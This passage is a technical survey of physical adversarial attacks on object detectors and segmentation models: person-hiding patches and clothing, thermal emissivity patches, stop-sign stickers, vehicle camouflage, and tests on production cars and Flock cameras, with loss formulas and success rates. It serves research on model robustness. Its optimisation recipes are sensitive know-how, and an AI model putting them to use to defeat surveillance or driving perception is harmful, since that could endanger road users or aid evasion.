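2. The program pastes the current patch at a fixed position in each person's box. It first varies the patch's size, brightness and contrast at random, rotates it by up to 20 degrees and adds noise, as in expectation over transformation (EOT).
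3. YOLOv2 processes the altered photographs, and the program computes a loss from its output.
4. The program adjusts the patch's pixels to lower the loss and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

The loss has three terms:

L = α · L_nps + β · L_tv + L_obj

L_obj is the highest objectness score in the image, so the optimisation always works on whichever candidate box currently scores highest.

L_nps is the non-printability score. Printers cannot reproduce every colour that a screen can show, so this term adds up the distance from each patch pixel p to the nearest colour c in a set C of printable colours:

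L_nps = Σ_p min_{c ∈ C} |p − c|

If a printer could produce only the grey levels 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8, a pixel of 0.95 would add 0.15 to the score and a pixel of 0.5 would add nothing.

L_tv is the total variation, which penalises differences between neighbouring pixels:

L_tv = Σ_{i,j} √( (p_{i,j} − p_{i+1,j})² + (p_{i,j} − p_{i,j+1})² )

A pixel of 0.5 with neighbours of 0.8 and 0.9 adds 0.5, while a pixel in a uniform area adds nothing. The term favours smooth areas of colour over fine noise, which a camera would blur. The weights α and β balance the three terms, and Thys and colleagues chose them by trial. In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) found that the two penalties mainly affect printability and smoothness, whereas simulating realistic viewing geometry makes a patch work from a wider range of views.

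Thys and colleagues compared three versions of the loss term L_obj on the INRIA pedestrian photographs, using YOLOv2's detections on the clean images as the correct answers. A patch of random noise lowered recall from 100% to 87.14%. A patch trained to minimise only the "person" class score lowered it to 77.58%, one trained to minimise the product of class score and objectness to 39.31%, and one trained to minimise objectness alone to 26.46%. Attacking the class score tends to make the detector label the person as something else. For example, one patch came to look like a teddy bear, and YOLOv2 labelled it as one.

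All these figures are for patches pasted into images. Thys and colleagues also filmed a printed patch and judged that it worked well when held in the right position, but they did not measure a success rate.

### From image files to posters

Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, measured both how patches transfer between object detectors and how much of their effect survives printing. Their loss covers every candidate box, not just the highest-scoring one:

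L_obj = E[ Σᵢ max(Sᵢ + 1, 0)² ]

Sᵢ is the raw score of candidate i, and a positive score means the model detects a person or object there. The average covers training images and random changes to the patch. Candidates with scores of 2, 0.5, −0.5 and −3 contribute 9, 2.25, 0.25 and 0, so boxes already far below the threshold don't influence how the patch is optimized.

Wu and colleagues trained their patches on 10,000 COCO photographs. The table shows the average precision for people in digital tests. The Faster R-CNN model in the table has a ResNet-50 backbone and uses features at several scales.

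| Patch on each person | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6 | 81.6 | 82.2 |
| Plain grey | 48.0 | 65.6 | 50.0 |
| Computed on YOLOv2 | 10.7 | 18.1 | 21.5 |
| Computed on Faster R-CNN | 22.6 | 40.2 | 23.5 |

The grey patch accounts for about half of the drop in Faster R-CNN's performance, just by covering part of each person. The patch computed on YOLOv2 transferred unusually well, and lowered Faster R-CNN's performance slightly more than the patch computed on Faster R-CNN itself.

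Wu and colleagues then printed ten patches as posters and photographed people holding them at 15 locations. The YOLOv2 patch again lowered average precision the most, but Faster R-CNN now lost only a little accuracy. Holding the same patch upside down made it much less effective, so the attack depends on the particular pattern and not just on the presence of a colourful rectangle.

To find out why printed patches work less well than digital ones, Wu and colleagues made "paper dolls" by printing 20 COCO photographs, laying printed patches on the people in them and photographing the result. This removed differences in scene, body and poster size, but the patches on the dolls worked only slightly better than the posters. The team concluded that most of the loss comes from the camera, through pixelation, compression and image processing. However, the test does not quite isolate the camera, because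 the dolls also lack the artificial edges of digitally pasted patches, which the team had suspected of helping the attack.

They also printed the patterns on sweatshirts and photographed the wearers from the front and back at ten locations. The best patterns made to fool YOLOv2 hid the wearer completely from that detector about 50% of the time, but they transferred poorly to other models. Average precision again fell further than this rate suggests because of fragmented boxes.

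### Cloth that moves

A T-shirt wrinkles as its wearer walks, which rotation and scaling alone cannot imitate. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, measured the wrinkles. They printed a checkerboard on a shirt, filmed people moving in it and tracked the corners of the squares from frame to frame. They then fitted a thin plate spline, a smooth warp defined by a set of control points:

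Δ(p) = a₀ + a₁φ + a₂ψ + Σᵢ cᵢ U(‖p̂ᵢ − p‖), where U(r) = r² log r

Δ is the distance that a point p, with coordinates φ and ψ, moves in one direction. The first three terms shift, stretch or skew the whole pattern, and the sum bends it around the control points p̂ᵢ. Fitting the weights a and c moves the checkerboard's corners to the positions the camera recorded. During optimisation, the program applies the same warps to the adversarial pattern.

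Xu and colleagues replaced the non-printability score with a colour model. They compared 960 digital colours with their printed versions and fitted a function that predicts how each colour will look in print.

The attack success rate here is the share of test frames in which the attack works. In the digital tests, a frame counted as a success only if the detector also found a second person in ordinary clothes, which rules out frames where it missed everyone.

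| Shirt | YOLOv2, digital | YOLOv2, physical | Faster R-CNN, digital | Faster R-CNN, physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the cloth model | 74% | 57% | 61% | 47% |
| Without the cloth model | 48% | 37% | 34% | 26% |
| Thys and colleagues' method | 24% | 18% | 22% | 14% |

Lighting probably explains much of the fall from 74% to 57%. The shirt succeeded against YOLOv2 in 64% of frames indoors but only 47% outdoors, where the light varied more. With new locations and wearers, the rate was 59%, so unfamiliar surroundings seem to have mattered less. The 74% from digital tests is also somewhat inflated because the test videos came from the same scenes as the training videos.

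The shirt worked well up to a viewing angle of about 20 degrees and a distance of 4 metres. The success rate dropped sharply at 30 degrees, because part of the pattern was out of view, and beyond 7 metres the camera could not capture the pattern clearly. The rate was also lower for a person sitting down (32%) than for one running in place (63%), because sitting hid more of the shirt.

Wu and colleagues also tried thin plate splines, but found that they made the patches worse and blamed a harder optimisation problem. This may be compatible with Xu and colleagues' result, because Wu and colleagues used random crumpling, while Xu and colleagues derived their warps from real cloth and so probably had fewer unrealistic shapes to optimise for.

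*3D Invisible Cloak* (2020) presents clothing designed to fool YOLOv2 that accounts for folds, body curvature, viewing angle and occlusion. The attack succeeded 86.56% of the time in digital tests. In physical tests, its success rate was up to 100% in static scenes and 77% in dynamic ones, so movement seems to matter here too.

Xu and colleagues' T-shirts transferred poorly between their two models. In digital tests, a shirt designed for one model fooled the other only 10% to 13% of the time. To fool both with one shirt, they gave more weight during optimisation to whichever model the pattern was fooling less. The resulting pattern fooled YOLOv2 in 53% of digital frames and Faster R-CNN in 47%, compared with 60% and 32% when the models were weighted equally.

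### Patterns that look natural

Most of these patches are garish enough to attract human attention. To make a less conspicuous patch, Hu, Kung and colleagues (2021), in *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors*, used a generative adversarial network (GAN), a model trained to produce realistic images. The GAN turns a list of numbers, z, into a picture, such as a dog. The attack leaves the GAN unchanged and adjusts z to lower the detector's highest confidence score for a person box.

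A GAN produces its most realistic pictures when the numbers in its input vector z are near zero, so the attack clips each one to between −τ and τ. A larger τ gives a stronger attack but a less natural picture. The default of 50 is a loose limit, since the numbers in z rarely exceed 3 during the GAN's training.

Making a patch look natural weakens the attack. In digital tests on INRIA, a dog patch computed on YOLOv2 lowered that model's mAP from 100 to 12.06, while Thys and colleagues' patch lowered it to 2.13 and a plain grey patch to 72.66. On Faster R-CNN, a dog patch computed on that model left mAP at 42.47, slightly higher than the 39.41 left by Thys and colleagues' patch, even though theirs was computed on YOLO. *AdvART* (2023) adds that such a method can draw only the kinds of object its GAN has learned and does not always produce a natural-looking picture.

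### Patterns for every angle and pose

A single patch on the chest disappears from view when the wearer turns. Covering the garment with copies of the patch only partly solves this, because the camera may then see pieces of several copies but no complete one. In *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022) designed a repeating texture in which any large enough piece works as a patch.

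They first trained a generator made only of convolutional layers, which apply the same operation everywhere, so it could produce patterns of any size. They then optimised a small square of the generator's input as though its opposite edges were joined. Random crops could run across these joins, so the pattern also had to fool the detector where one repeat meets the next.

On YOLOv2, random pieces of this texture lowered average precision from 100 to 36.2 in digital tests. Thys and colleagues' whole patch lowered it about as much, to 35.2, but random pieces of a tiled version lowered it only to 82.7. The 2021 study reported a much lower score, 2.13, for the same patch, model and test set. The patches probably covered more of each person in 2021, since random colours alone lowered the score to 75.0 in that study but only to 96.3 in this one.

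In the physical test, three people wearing the clothes turned slowly in a circle 2 metres from a camera, indoors and outdoors. The success rate is the share of frames with no sufficiently accurate box on the wearer, averaged over nine confidence thresholds. It was 89.3% for a dress, 77.1% for a T-shirt and 28.7% for a skirt, compared with 9.2% for clothing with random colours. Larger garments show the camera more of the texture. The rate was close to 100% from the front and back, but dropped from the side, where less cloth was visible, and at longer distances. Textures aimed at Faster R-CNN succeeded 93.0% of the time. Hu and colleagues describe transfer between models as "not very good".

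People do more than turn on the spot, so *UV-Attack* (Li, Liang and Xiao, 2025) trained its clothing on poses that the wearer had never adopted on film. It uses a neural radiance field (NeRF), a network that learns from video how a subject looks from any viewpoint. An ordinary NeRF stores colours in its weights, which makes clothes hard to change. The version in *UV-Attack* instead outputs a body part and a position on a flat texture map for each pixel. The clothes can then be changed by editing only the map, and rendering a new image takes less than half a second.

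At each step, the program draws random poses, viewpoints, lighting and backgrounds and renders the person in them. It then lowers the average confidence of the box that best matches the person:

minimise over z: E[ confidence(x(z, pose, camera, light, background)) ]

Here z is the starting noise of Stable Diffusion, the image generator that draws the pattern, and x is the rendered image. In digital tests on 1,000 new poses, the attack succeeded 92.75% of the time on Fast R-CNN, the predecessor of Faster R-CNN, where success means that no box reaches an IoU of 0.5 with the person. The rate was still 85.65% when almost any overlapping box counted as a detection.

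Li and colleagues also retested earlier attacks in their simulator. AdvCamou, a 2023 clothing attack based on a rigid 3D model, succeeded 97.20% of the time with a fixed pose but only 25.50% with varied poses. UV-Attack's rates were 98.36% and 85.80%. These results are good evidence that pose matters, though the simulator may underestimate some of the earlier attacks. The repeating texture reached only 22.54% with a fixed pose, far below the 93.0% that Hu and colleagues measured with real clothes against a similar detector. Li and colleagues' stricter rule for counting a person as hidden may explain part of the gap.

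Covering more of the body again helped. A pattern on the upper body alone succeeded 23.26% of the time, and adding the arms and thighs raised this to 84.35%. Li and colleagues therefore made long-sleeved tops and trousers for the physical tests. These succeeded in 82% of frames on Fast R-CNN, 78% on Mask R-CNN and 65% on Deformable DETR. In a separate test on an R-CNN model, at distances of 1 to 5 metres in six settings, the success rate was 92% to 98%. The paper's introduction gives 85%. Li and colleagues do not explain these differences or the fall from 92.75% to 82%. Printing is one possible cause of the fall, since the attack's objective has no term for printable colours.

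The abstract also reports a 49.5% success rate on the newer YOLOv8 in black-box tests. That figure comes from a digital transfer test without varied poses, so it does not show how well the clothes would hide a moving person from YOLOv8.

### Newer models and the Weckert shirt

The basic method has changed little since 2019. Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, used it against YOLOv10. Because YOLOv10 has no objectness score, they minimised its person confidence, along with a smoothness term and a term that keeps colours within the valid range. Grey patches on half of the people lowered average precision from 0.59 to 0.52. In one series of tests, which included versions of YOLOv10 trained to resist patches, adversarial patches lowered it by up to a further 0.16. These tests were also digital.

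In the 404 Media article *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, Koebler (2026) reported that the artist Simon Weckert had demonstrated a shirt of this kind that year. Weckert designed the green and pink pattern in response to police cameras at a Berlin underground station. The box labelled "PERSON" disappeared from the screen when Koebler held the shirt in front of himself and came back when he moved it away.

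The camera was Weckert's own and ran YOLO, but the article does not say which version. It reports no success rate or comparison with an ordinary shirt, which would also have covered much of Koebler's body. Holding up a shirt is more like holding up Thys and colleagues' cardboard than wearing clothing while moving. The police have not said which model they use, so Weckert does not claim that the shirt works on their cameras. He plans a new pattern for each new version of YOLO.

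### Infrared cameras

Printed colours are no help against a thermal camera, which records the long-wave infrared radiation (wavelengths of 8 to 14 micrometres) that surfaces give off. Its image has a single brightness channel, which depends on a surface's temperature and on its emissivity, the share of the maximum possible radiation that it emits at that temperature. Summed over all wavelengths, the radiation leaving an opaque surface is roughly:

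M = εσT⁴ + (1 − ε)σT_s⁴

Here ε is the emissivity, σ is a physical constant, T is the surface's temperature and T_s that of its surroundings, both in kelvin. The second term is reflected radiation. For clothing at 32 °C in surroundings at 20 °C, lowering the emissivity from 0.95 to 0.63 reduces M from about 487 to 464 watts per square metre, so the clothing looks almost 4 °C cooler although its temperature is unchanged.

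Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *AdvDyn*, used this effect to draw patterns on people. Their patch is a coarse grid in which each cell has either low or normal emissivity. The patch is optimised to make the model's internal features for the person resemble those of the background. Because a cell cannot be half foil, the optimisation uses a smooth approximation of the two-way choice, which provides gradients and still produces a pattern that the team can build.

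In digital tests, an 8-by-6 grid hid people from YOLOv5 81.18% of the time on FLIR, a public set of thermal images, and 95.59% of the time on the team's own images. The FLIR patch was much less effective against some other models, hiding people from DETR 49.54% of the time and from YOLOv8 23.95% of the time.

The team first built fixed patches from aluminium foil and insulating tape, then a 6-by-4 array of cells whose emissivity changes with a small voltage. The array can switch between a pattern optimised for open country and one optimised for cities. The table gives the success rates in outdoor physical tests.

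| Pattern | Foil and tape, field | Foil and tape, city | Switchable array, field | Switchable array, city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 82.42% | 52.78% | – | – |
| Field | 91.18% | 31.03% | 82.35% | 41.67% |
| City | 68.57% | 80.43% | 68.63% | 56.25% |

The general foil patch reached 94.45% indoors, so the outdoor background caused most of its drop. Chen and colleagues attribute the low city rate to heat patterns and straight edges on buildings, which change the features the model responds to. Matching the pattern to the scene reverses much of the drop, but a pattern matched to the wrong scene does worse than the general one.

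The array was weaker than foil when each used the right pattern, especially in the city. It has fewer cells, and in the digital tests a 6-by-4 grid scored about 7 points lower than an 8-by-6 one. Its emissivity also changes by only 0.32, so its cells differed by 2 to 3 °C on camera.

The abstract reports success rates of up to 91.55% for the switchable patches, but the highest rate in the array's own results is 82.35%. The higher figure may be a sum rather than a measurement, since it is exactly 15 points above 76.55%, the average of the general foil patch's three rates, and Chen and colleagues put the benefit of switching at 13 to 15%.

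## Patterns on vehicles and road signs, and how well they work outside the laboratory

A road sign is easier to attack than a shirt because it is flat, rigid and nearly identical everywhere. But as a car approaches, the sign grows within seconds from a few pixels to a large part of the picture, and the attack has to keep working throughout, which early attempts failed to do. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) tested YOLO and Faster R-CNN on printed signs that had fooled a classifier given pictures already cropped to the sign. Both detectors, which have to locate the sign in the full picture, still recognised the signs.

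### Stop signs

Two attacks designed for object detectors followed in 2018. Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018), in *ShapeShifter*, computed stop signs that Faster R-CNN would label as something else. Their program pastes the sign into many background photographs with random changes, as in expectation over transformation (EOT), and minimises:

E[ (1/m) Σᵢ L(F(rᵢ), y′) ] + c · ‖x′ − x‖²

The first term averages the loss for the wrong label y′ over all m region proposals rᵢ, so the attack has to get every proposal classified as y′. The second term, weighted by c, keeps the altered sign x′ close to the original x. The step that prunes the proposals has no usable gradient, so the program finds new proposals in each round and treats them as fixed. The program changes only the red part of the sign, so the word "STOP" stays legible.

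The team photographed the printed signs indoors from 15 positions, at distances of 1.5 to 12 metres and angles of up to 60 degrees. Faster R-CNN labelled one sign a person, as intended, in 13 of the 15 photographs. It labelled another a sports ball, as intended, in only 6 and a cake in 8. Every sign failed at 60 degrees, a distortion that the optimisation had not simulated. These signs had conspicuous patterns, and versions with fainter patterns did much worse.

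Chen and colleagues then drove slowly towards the conspicuous signs in a car park, with a phone filming through the windscreen and a real stop sign standing beside each altered one. In 1,217 frames from three drives, the model recognised the real sign in every frame and an altered sign in only one. In about 70% of frames it detected nothing where the altered sign stood, so the attack hid signs more often than it relabelled them. The effect was largely specific to the attacked model. Six other object detectors still recognised a third sign, computed without targeting a particular wrong label, as a stop sign in all 15 indoor photographs.

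Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, tried to prevent detectors from finding a stop sign. YOLOv2 predicts five boxes for each cell of a 19-by-19 grid, and their attack lowers the highest stop-sign probability among all 1,805 boxes. They tested a poster covering the whole sign and a pair of rectangular stickers, filming each from a starting distance of about 9 metres until the sign left the frame. The table gives the share of frames in which the object detector found no stop sign.

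| Object detector | Poster, indoors | Poster, outdoors | Stickers, indoors | Stickers, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 (white-box) | 85.6% | 72.5% | 85.0% | 63.5% |
| Faster R-CNN (transfer) | 85.9% | 40.2% | 58.9% | 18.9% |

The transfer rates look better than those of ShapeShifter, but the two teams used different confidence thresholds to decide whether a sign was hidden. The Faster R-CNN that Eykholt and colleagues used reports only objects with a confidence of at least 80%, so a sign detected with 70% confidence counted as hidden. For ShapeShifter, Chen and colleagues used a threshold of 30%.

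Eykholt and colleagues also made stickers that YOLOv2 detects as stop signs. With the stickers on a cupboard and an office wall, it falsely detected stop signs in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video.

### Camouflage for whole vehicles

Vehicle camouflage covers the whole body with a texture, because a camera may see a car from any side. The attacker works with a 3D mesh of the car and a differentiable renderer, a program that draws the textured mesh and can also calculate how each point of the texture affects each pixel of the drawing. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, write one round of the process as:

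I_adv = m ⊙ R(θ_p, θ_l, M, T) + (1 − m) ⊙ I

The renderer R draws the mesh M with the texture T, for a given camera position θ_p and lighting θ_l. The mask m marks the car's pixels, which come from the rendering, while the rest come from the background image I. An object detector processes the result, and the gradient of the loss passes back through the renderer to the texture. An ordinary renderer interrupts that gradient at the car's outline, because each pixel there belongs either to the car or to the background. The renderer in this method avoids this by blending the two gradually.

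*R-PGA*, a method that Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *R-PGA*, describe, replaces the hand-built mesh with a reconstruction of a real car:

1. From a few photographs, the program builds the scene out of 3D Gaussians, which are soft-edged ellipsoids with a position, shape, opacity and colour.
2. It separates the car's material from the light falling on it. In the standard form of this technique, a surface can change colour with the viewing direction. The team's earlier attack could therefore settle on a different pattern for each viewpoint, which no single paint job can reproduce.
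3. It picks a camera angle, distance and lighting, and renders the car. A second model relights the background to match.
4. It adjusts the car's surface to make the object detector fail.
5. It looks for the conditions in which the camouflage works worst and concentrates on those.
6. It extracts one texture from the finished model.

The fifth step addresses a weakness that EOT has because it optimises an average. Suppose one camouflage leaves the car with a confidence of 0.1 from nine viewpoints and 0.9 from a tenth, while another leaves 0.2 from all ten. The first has the lower, and therefore better, average of 0.18, but an object detector with a threshold of 0.25 would still find that car from the tenth viewpoint, while it would miss the car with the second camouflage from all ten.

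Lou and colleagues report that, compared with the best rival method, R-PGA lowered average precision by a further 6.56% in digital tests and 6.12% in physical ones. The similar gains suggest that the improvement persists when the camouflage is printed, but they only compare R-PGA with other camouflage and don't show how often a detector would miss the car.

Getting an adversarial texture to work on models it wasn't optimized against remains difficult. The usual remedy is to optimize it against several surrogate models together, but their gradients often point in opposite directions and cancel out. When Liu and colleagues gave an existing ensemble method a set of very different surrogates, its textures transferred worse than those of a rival method that used only one. Their own method uses the angle between gradients to avoid pairs of surrogates whose gradients are nearly identical or strongly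 opposed, then realigns the conflicting parts of the gradients before summing them.

When a driving system combines several cameras, the same texture also has to be rendered correctly for all of them at once. *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (2026) therefore calculates each camera's position relative to the target vehicle. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) instead edits photographs of vehicles directly. The resulting camouflage is less noticeable to people, but the method does not model the car's shape or how the pattern changes with the viewpoint.

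### Vehicles seen from above

When a detector views a car from above, an attacker can also use the ground around the car. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) compares a patch of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the roof with long strips laid beside the vehicle. The white-box attack targets a YOLOv3 model trained on overhead images and uses much the same loss as the printed patches for people. Without a patch, the model's mAP was 56.22. The last column gives the average percentage by which the optimised patch lowered a car's objectness score.

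| Patch (digital tests) | mAP, random pattern | mAP, optimised pattern | Objectness reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the roof | 20.01 | 5.98 | 72.59% |
| Strips on three sides | 27.28 | 7.46 | 85.51% |
| Strips on two sides | 39.65 | 10.85 | 67.43% |

Woo and Lee conclude that the three strips work best in digital tests. This is true for objectness, but the roof patch lowered mAP slightly more. They also attribute the damage mainly to the optimised patterns, but for the roof patch, a random pattern alone accounts for 36 of the 50 points lost. Their finding that simulating rain, fog and snow during optimisation does not help also depends on the measure, because patches optimised with weather lowered mAP more than those optimised without it in all six comparisons.

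The physical tests used cameras at heights of about 40 and 60 metres. The measure is the average objectness score with the patch divided by the average without it, so lower is better for the attacker. In a side street, the roof patch left 20% to 34% of the original score, roughly in line with the digital tests. The strips on the ground left 43% for one car and 75% for another, compared with about 15% in the digital tests. Strips depend on exact placement, whereas a roof patch moves with the car. In a car park, however, the roof patch left between 21% and 75%. The caption of the physical results cites a 2022 study by Du and colleagues, so these measurements may not be new.

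### Mapping where a patch works

A single success rate conceals how much depends on where the camera stands. AdvScene, which Yuan and Zhang developed, measures this for one patch at a time. It reconstructs a real scene from photographs, again as 3D Gaussians. An existing attack then computes a patch for one chosen view, the anchor view, and AdvScene fixes that patch to the object's surface in the reconstruction. From then on the patch never changes. The program renders the scene under many camera conditions θ and records the set in which the attack succeeds, which the paper calls the operational envelope:

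E = { θ : the attack succeeds under θ }

To check AdvScene's renderings, Yuan and Zhang printed patches for seven objects, including three road signs, a laptop and a book, and took about 305 photographs of each scene. They compared the patches' success rates in these photographs with those in renderings from the same positions, and with those in images made by the common shortcut of warping the flat patch and pasting it onto the picture.

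| Distance | Viewing angle | Photographs | AdvScene | Pasted patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.57% | 58.55% | 50.02% |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.22% | 31.71% | 57.66% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.19% | 0.00% | 59.85% |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 60.71% | 63.74% | 44.47% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 48.96% | 53.40% | 47.19% |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.89% | 61.63% | 55.60% |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.70% | 42.17% | 13.89% |
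| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.24% | 34.79% | 8.33% |
| All | All | 45.26% | 45.96% | 51.72% |

The paper's headline figures are a consistency of 99.30% for AdvScene and 93.54% for pasted patches. Each is 100% minus the gap between the overall success rates in the last row. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel in those rates, so 99.30% is not the share of photographs for which AdvScene predicted the right outcome. The separate rows show where each method was wrong. In close, steep views, the real patch almost never worked, while the pasted one succeeded about 60% of the time because it stayed readable. Beyond 3 metres, AdvScene overestimated the attack's success rate by 15 to 17 percentage points.

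That weakness matters on roads because cameras there usually capture signs from much further away. The physical check also used an image classifier, so it does not directly validate the results for object detectors.

Yuan and Zhang then rendered 2,457 views of each of 59 scenes from CO3D, a dataset of everyday objects filmed from all sides, and 28 scenes with traffic signs from Waymo's driving data. They varied nine camera settings, such as direction, distance and zoom. For attacks that hide an object, they subtracted the failures that occurred without a patch, since a detector may miss a distant sign anyway.

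On CO3D, patches meant to produce a chosen wrong label worked best near the anchor view and lost effect sharply as the camera turned, moved or zoomed out. Rolling the camera mattered little, because the patch keeps its shape and size. Attacks that only had to hide the object from YOLOv8 or RT-DETR, a fast relative of DETR, tolerated more camera movement but also weakened. Yuan and Zhang plot these declines for each setting but give no overall rate of collapse. In their photographs taken within a metre, the success rate fell from 62.57% nearly head-on to 0.19% beyond 45 degrees. Photographs taken from 1 to 3 metres showed no such fall.

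On the Waymo scenes, attack success fell faster and unevenly. Because a roadside sign is to one side of the car, moving the camera one way makes the sign appear smaller and at a steeper angle, while moving it the other way may help the attack. The two object detectors also failed in different regions, even along the same route.

Larger patches were more effective but failed at similar angles and distances. Without EOT, patches had almost no effect away from the anchor view. Simulating only blur and camera noise helped very little, and larger simulated changes brought no consistent gain beyond a certain range.

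### Traffic-sign recognition in production cars

An object detector in a car is one part of a larger system, and the other parts may counteract an attack on it. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled a commercial car's perception system in real driving. The results of the broadest test since then are less alarming.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, from leading brands in the United States. They rebuilt three published attacks that hide signs, including one by Eykholt and colleagues, and computed each on two surrogate models, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. Two of the cars recognise stop signs and three recognise speed limits, which gave 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and surrogate.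 The team drove past each sign three times at 5 miles per hour in an empty rooftop car park.

The car displayed the sign correctly every time in 28 of the 30 combinations. In the other two, both against the same car's stop-sign recognition, the attack succeeded on all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer attacks in the original papers. The cars displayed ordinary signs correctly in every run. The team reported its results to the manufacturers and agreed not to name the vulnerable car.

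Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars store the signs they detect. To test this, they showed a parked car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to 60 seconds, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still acted on the sign after a minute and discarded it only after passing its location. Eykholt and colleagues had expected a real system to rely on the majority of frames, but a single second of recognition can be enough for an attack on these cars.

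Suppose a car has k chances to memorise a sign on its approach, and an attack succeeds with probability f at each one. A hiding attack has to succeed every time, while an attack that makes a false sign appear has to succeed only once:

hiding = fᵏ  appearing = 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

With f = 0.8 and k = 5, the hiding attack works 33% of the time and the appearing attack 99.97%. In the full version, f varies with distance and k with the car's speed.

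Wang and colleagues applied this to printed signs filmed outdoors. In white-box tests, the attack from Eykholt and colleagues succeeded in 56.8% of frames on average. It succeeded in almost every frame beyond 20 metres but in only 10% of frames at 5 to 10 metres, where a car would read the sign and store it in memory. Accounting for this memory cut its success rate to 6.6%. The success rates of the other two hiding attacks fell from 87.1% to 45.1% and from 47.5% to 5.2%. For an attack in one of the same papers that creates false signs, the rate rose to 87.6% in white-box tests and 64.2% in transfer tests. False signs may therefore be the greater danger, though the team did not test them on the four cars. Comparing two models' outputs is one way to detect false signs.

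Memory cannot fully explain the cars' resistance. The one car that showed no memory resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign recognition, and the car that was fooled twice does have a memory for signs. The formula also treats successive chances as independent. A patch that works at one distance is probably more likely to work at the next, in which case the formula underestimates how often hiding attacks succeed.

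The low speed may also have favoured the cars. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 miles per hour but less than 4 at 30, so it has fewer chances to recognise a hidden sign at normal speed. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results cover at least 33.2% of such systems sold in the United States in 2023, but that figure counts every car sold by five brands, one of which they did not test.

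### The car wrap aimed at Flock cameras

In August 2026, the security professional Bill Swearingen claimed success against another commercial system, Flock's roadside cameras, which read number plates and which police use to search for vehicles. According to TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026), Swearingen and the video company Donut Media covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in a computer-generated pattern and drove it past a Flock camera during the Def Con security conference in Las Vegas. Swearingen told TechCrunch that they had "proved it was effective."

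The description of the test does not include the number of passes, a success rate or a comparison with the same car in an ordinary wrap, and it does not define "effective". The pattern is supposed to stop the software from recognising the car as a vehicle, though the camera still records it. Whether the system also failed to read the plate is a separate question, and probably matters more to a driver who wants to avoid being tracked. Donut Media had not released its video when TechSpot published the story.

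Swearingen also said that his patterns had defeated all 11 open-source algorithms he tried, some of them used in systems associated with Flock. He reported about 31 million tests. However, success against open-source models is weak evidence about a commercial product, as the experiments with production cars showed. Tsui (2026), in *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms*, claims more modestly that such patterns "can hinder some surveillance algorithms".

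## Pixel changes that corrupt a whole segmentation map

A segmentation model labels every pixel instead of drawing boxes, so to corrupt its whole output, one perturbation has to change almost every label. The main attacks of this kind are white-box and alter the image file. They are all versions of projected gradient descent (PGD) and differ mainly in how much weight they give each pixel.

### Why the obvious attack is weak

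The obvious method is to run PGD on the loss that trained the model. For segmentation this is usually the cross-entropy, averaged over all N pixels:

L = (1/N) Σᵢ −log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability the model assigns to the correct class of pixel i. A classifier makes one decision per image, so a higher loss brings the attack closer to success. In segmentation, the average loss can rise without any predicted label changing, because −log pᵢ has no upper limit and can keep growing on pixels the model already misclassifies.

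Suppose the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 at one pixel and 0.01 at another. The second pixel is already misclassified, so lowering its probability to 0.001 adds 2.3 to the summed loss without changing the map. Lowering the first pixel's probability from 0.9 to 0.4 would probably change its label, but adds only 0.8 to the loss.

The gradient has the same bias. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the correct class's raw score has size 1 − p, which is 0.1 for the correctly classified pixel and 0.99 for the misclassified one. The misclassified pixel therefore counts about ten times as much, although this calculation leaves out how strongly each pixel's scores respond to changes in the image. PGD uses only the sign of the combined gradient, so scaling the whole loss makes no difference, but the direction of each step depends on the pixels' relative weights.

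*SegPGD* (Gu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) tracked the loss during such attacks and found that most of it came from pixels that were already misclassified. The attack can still succeed, but it needs many steps because each one has less effect on the pixels that are still classified correctly.

### The belief that segmentation models are naturally robust

In *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017) attacked eight segmentation architectures using the ordinary training loss and recommended some of the architectures for safety-critical uses "due to their inherent robustness". The phrase compared the architectures with one another, but Gu and colleagues cite the paper as showing that standard segmentation models are inherently robust. Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026) write in *TsallisPGD* that early work of this kind created a "mistaken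 belief" that segmentation models are more robust than classifiers.

Some of the apparent robustness came from stopping the attacks early. Arnab and colleagues borrowed a rule from image classification that sets the number of steps to ε + 4 or 1.25ε rounded up, whichever is smaller, where ε is the budget in brightness levels. A budget of 0.25/255 allows one step, which lowered the score of PSPNet, a widely used segmentation model, from 74.4 to 58.5 mIoU on the street scenes of the Cityscapes dataset. A budget of 8/255 allows ten steps, which lowered it to 8.9.

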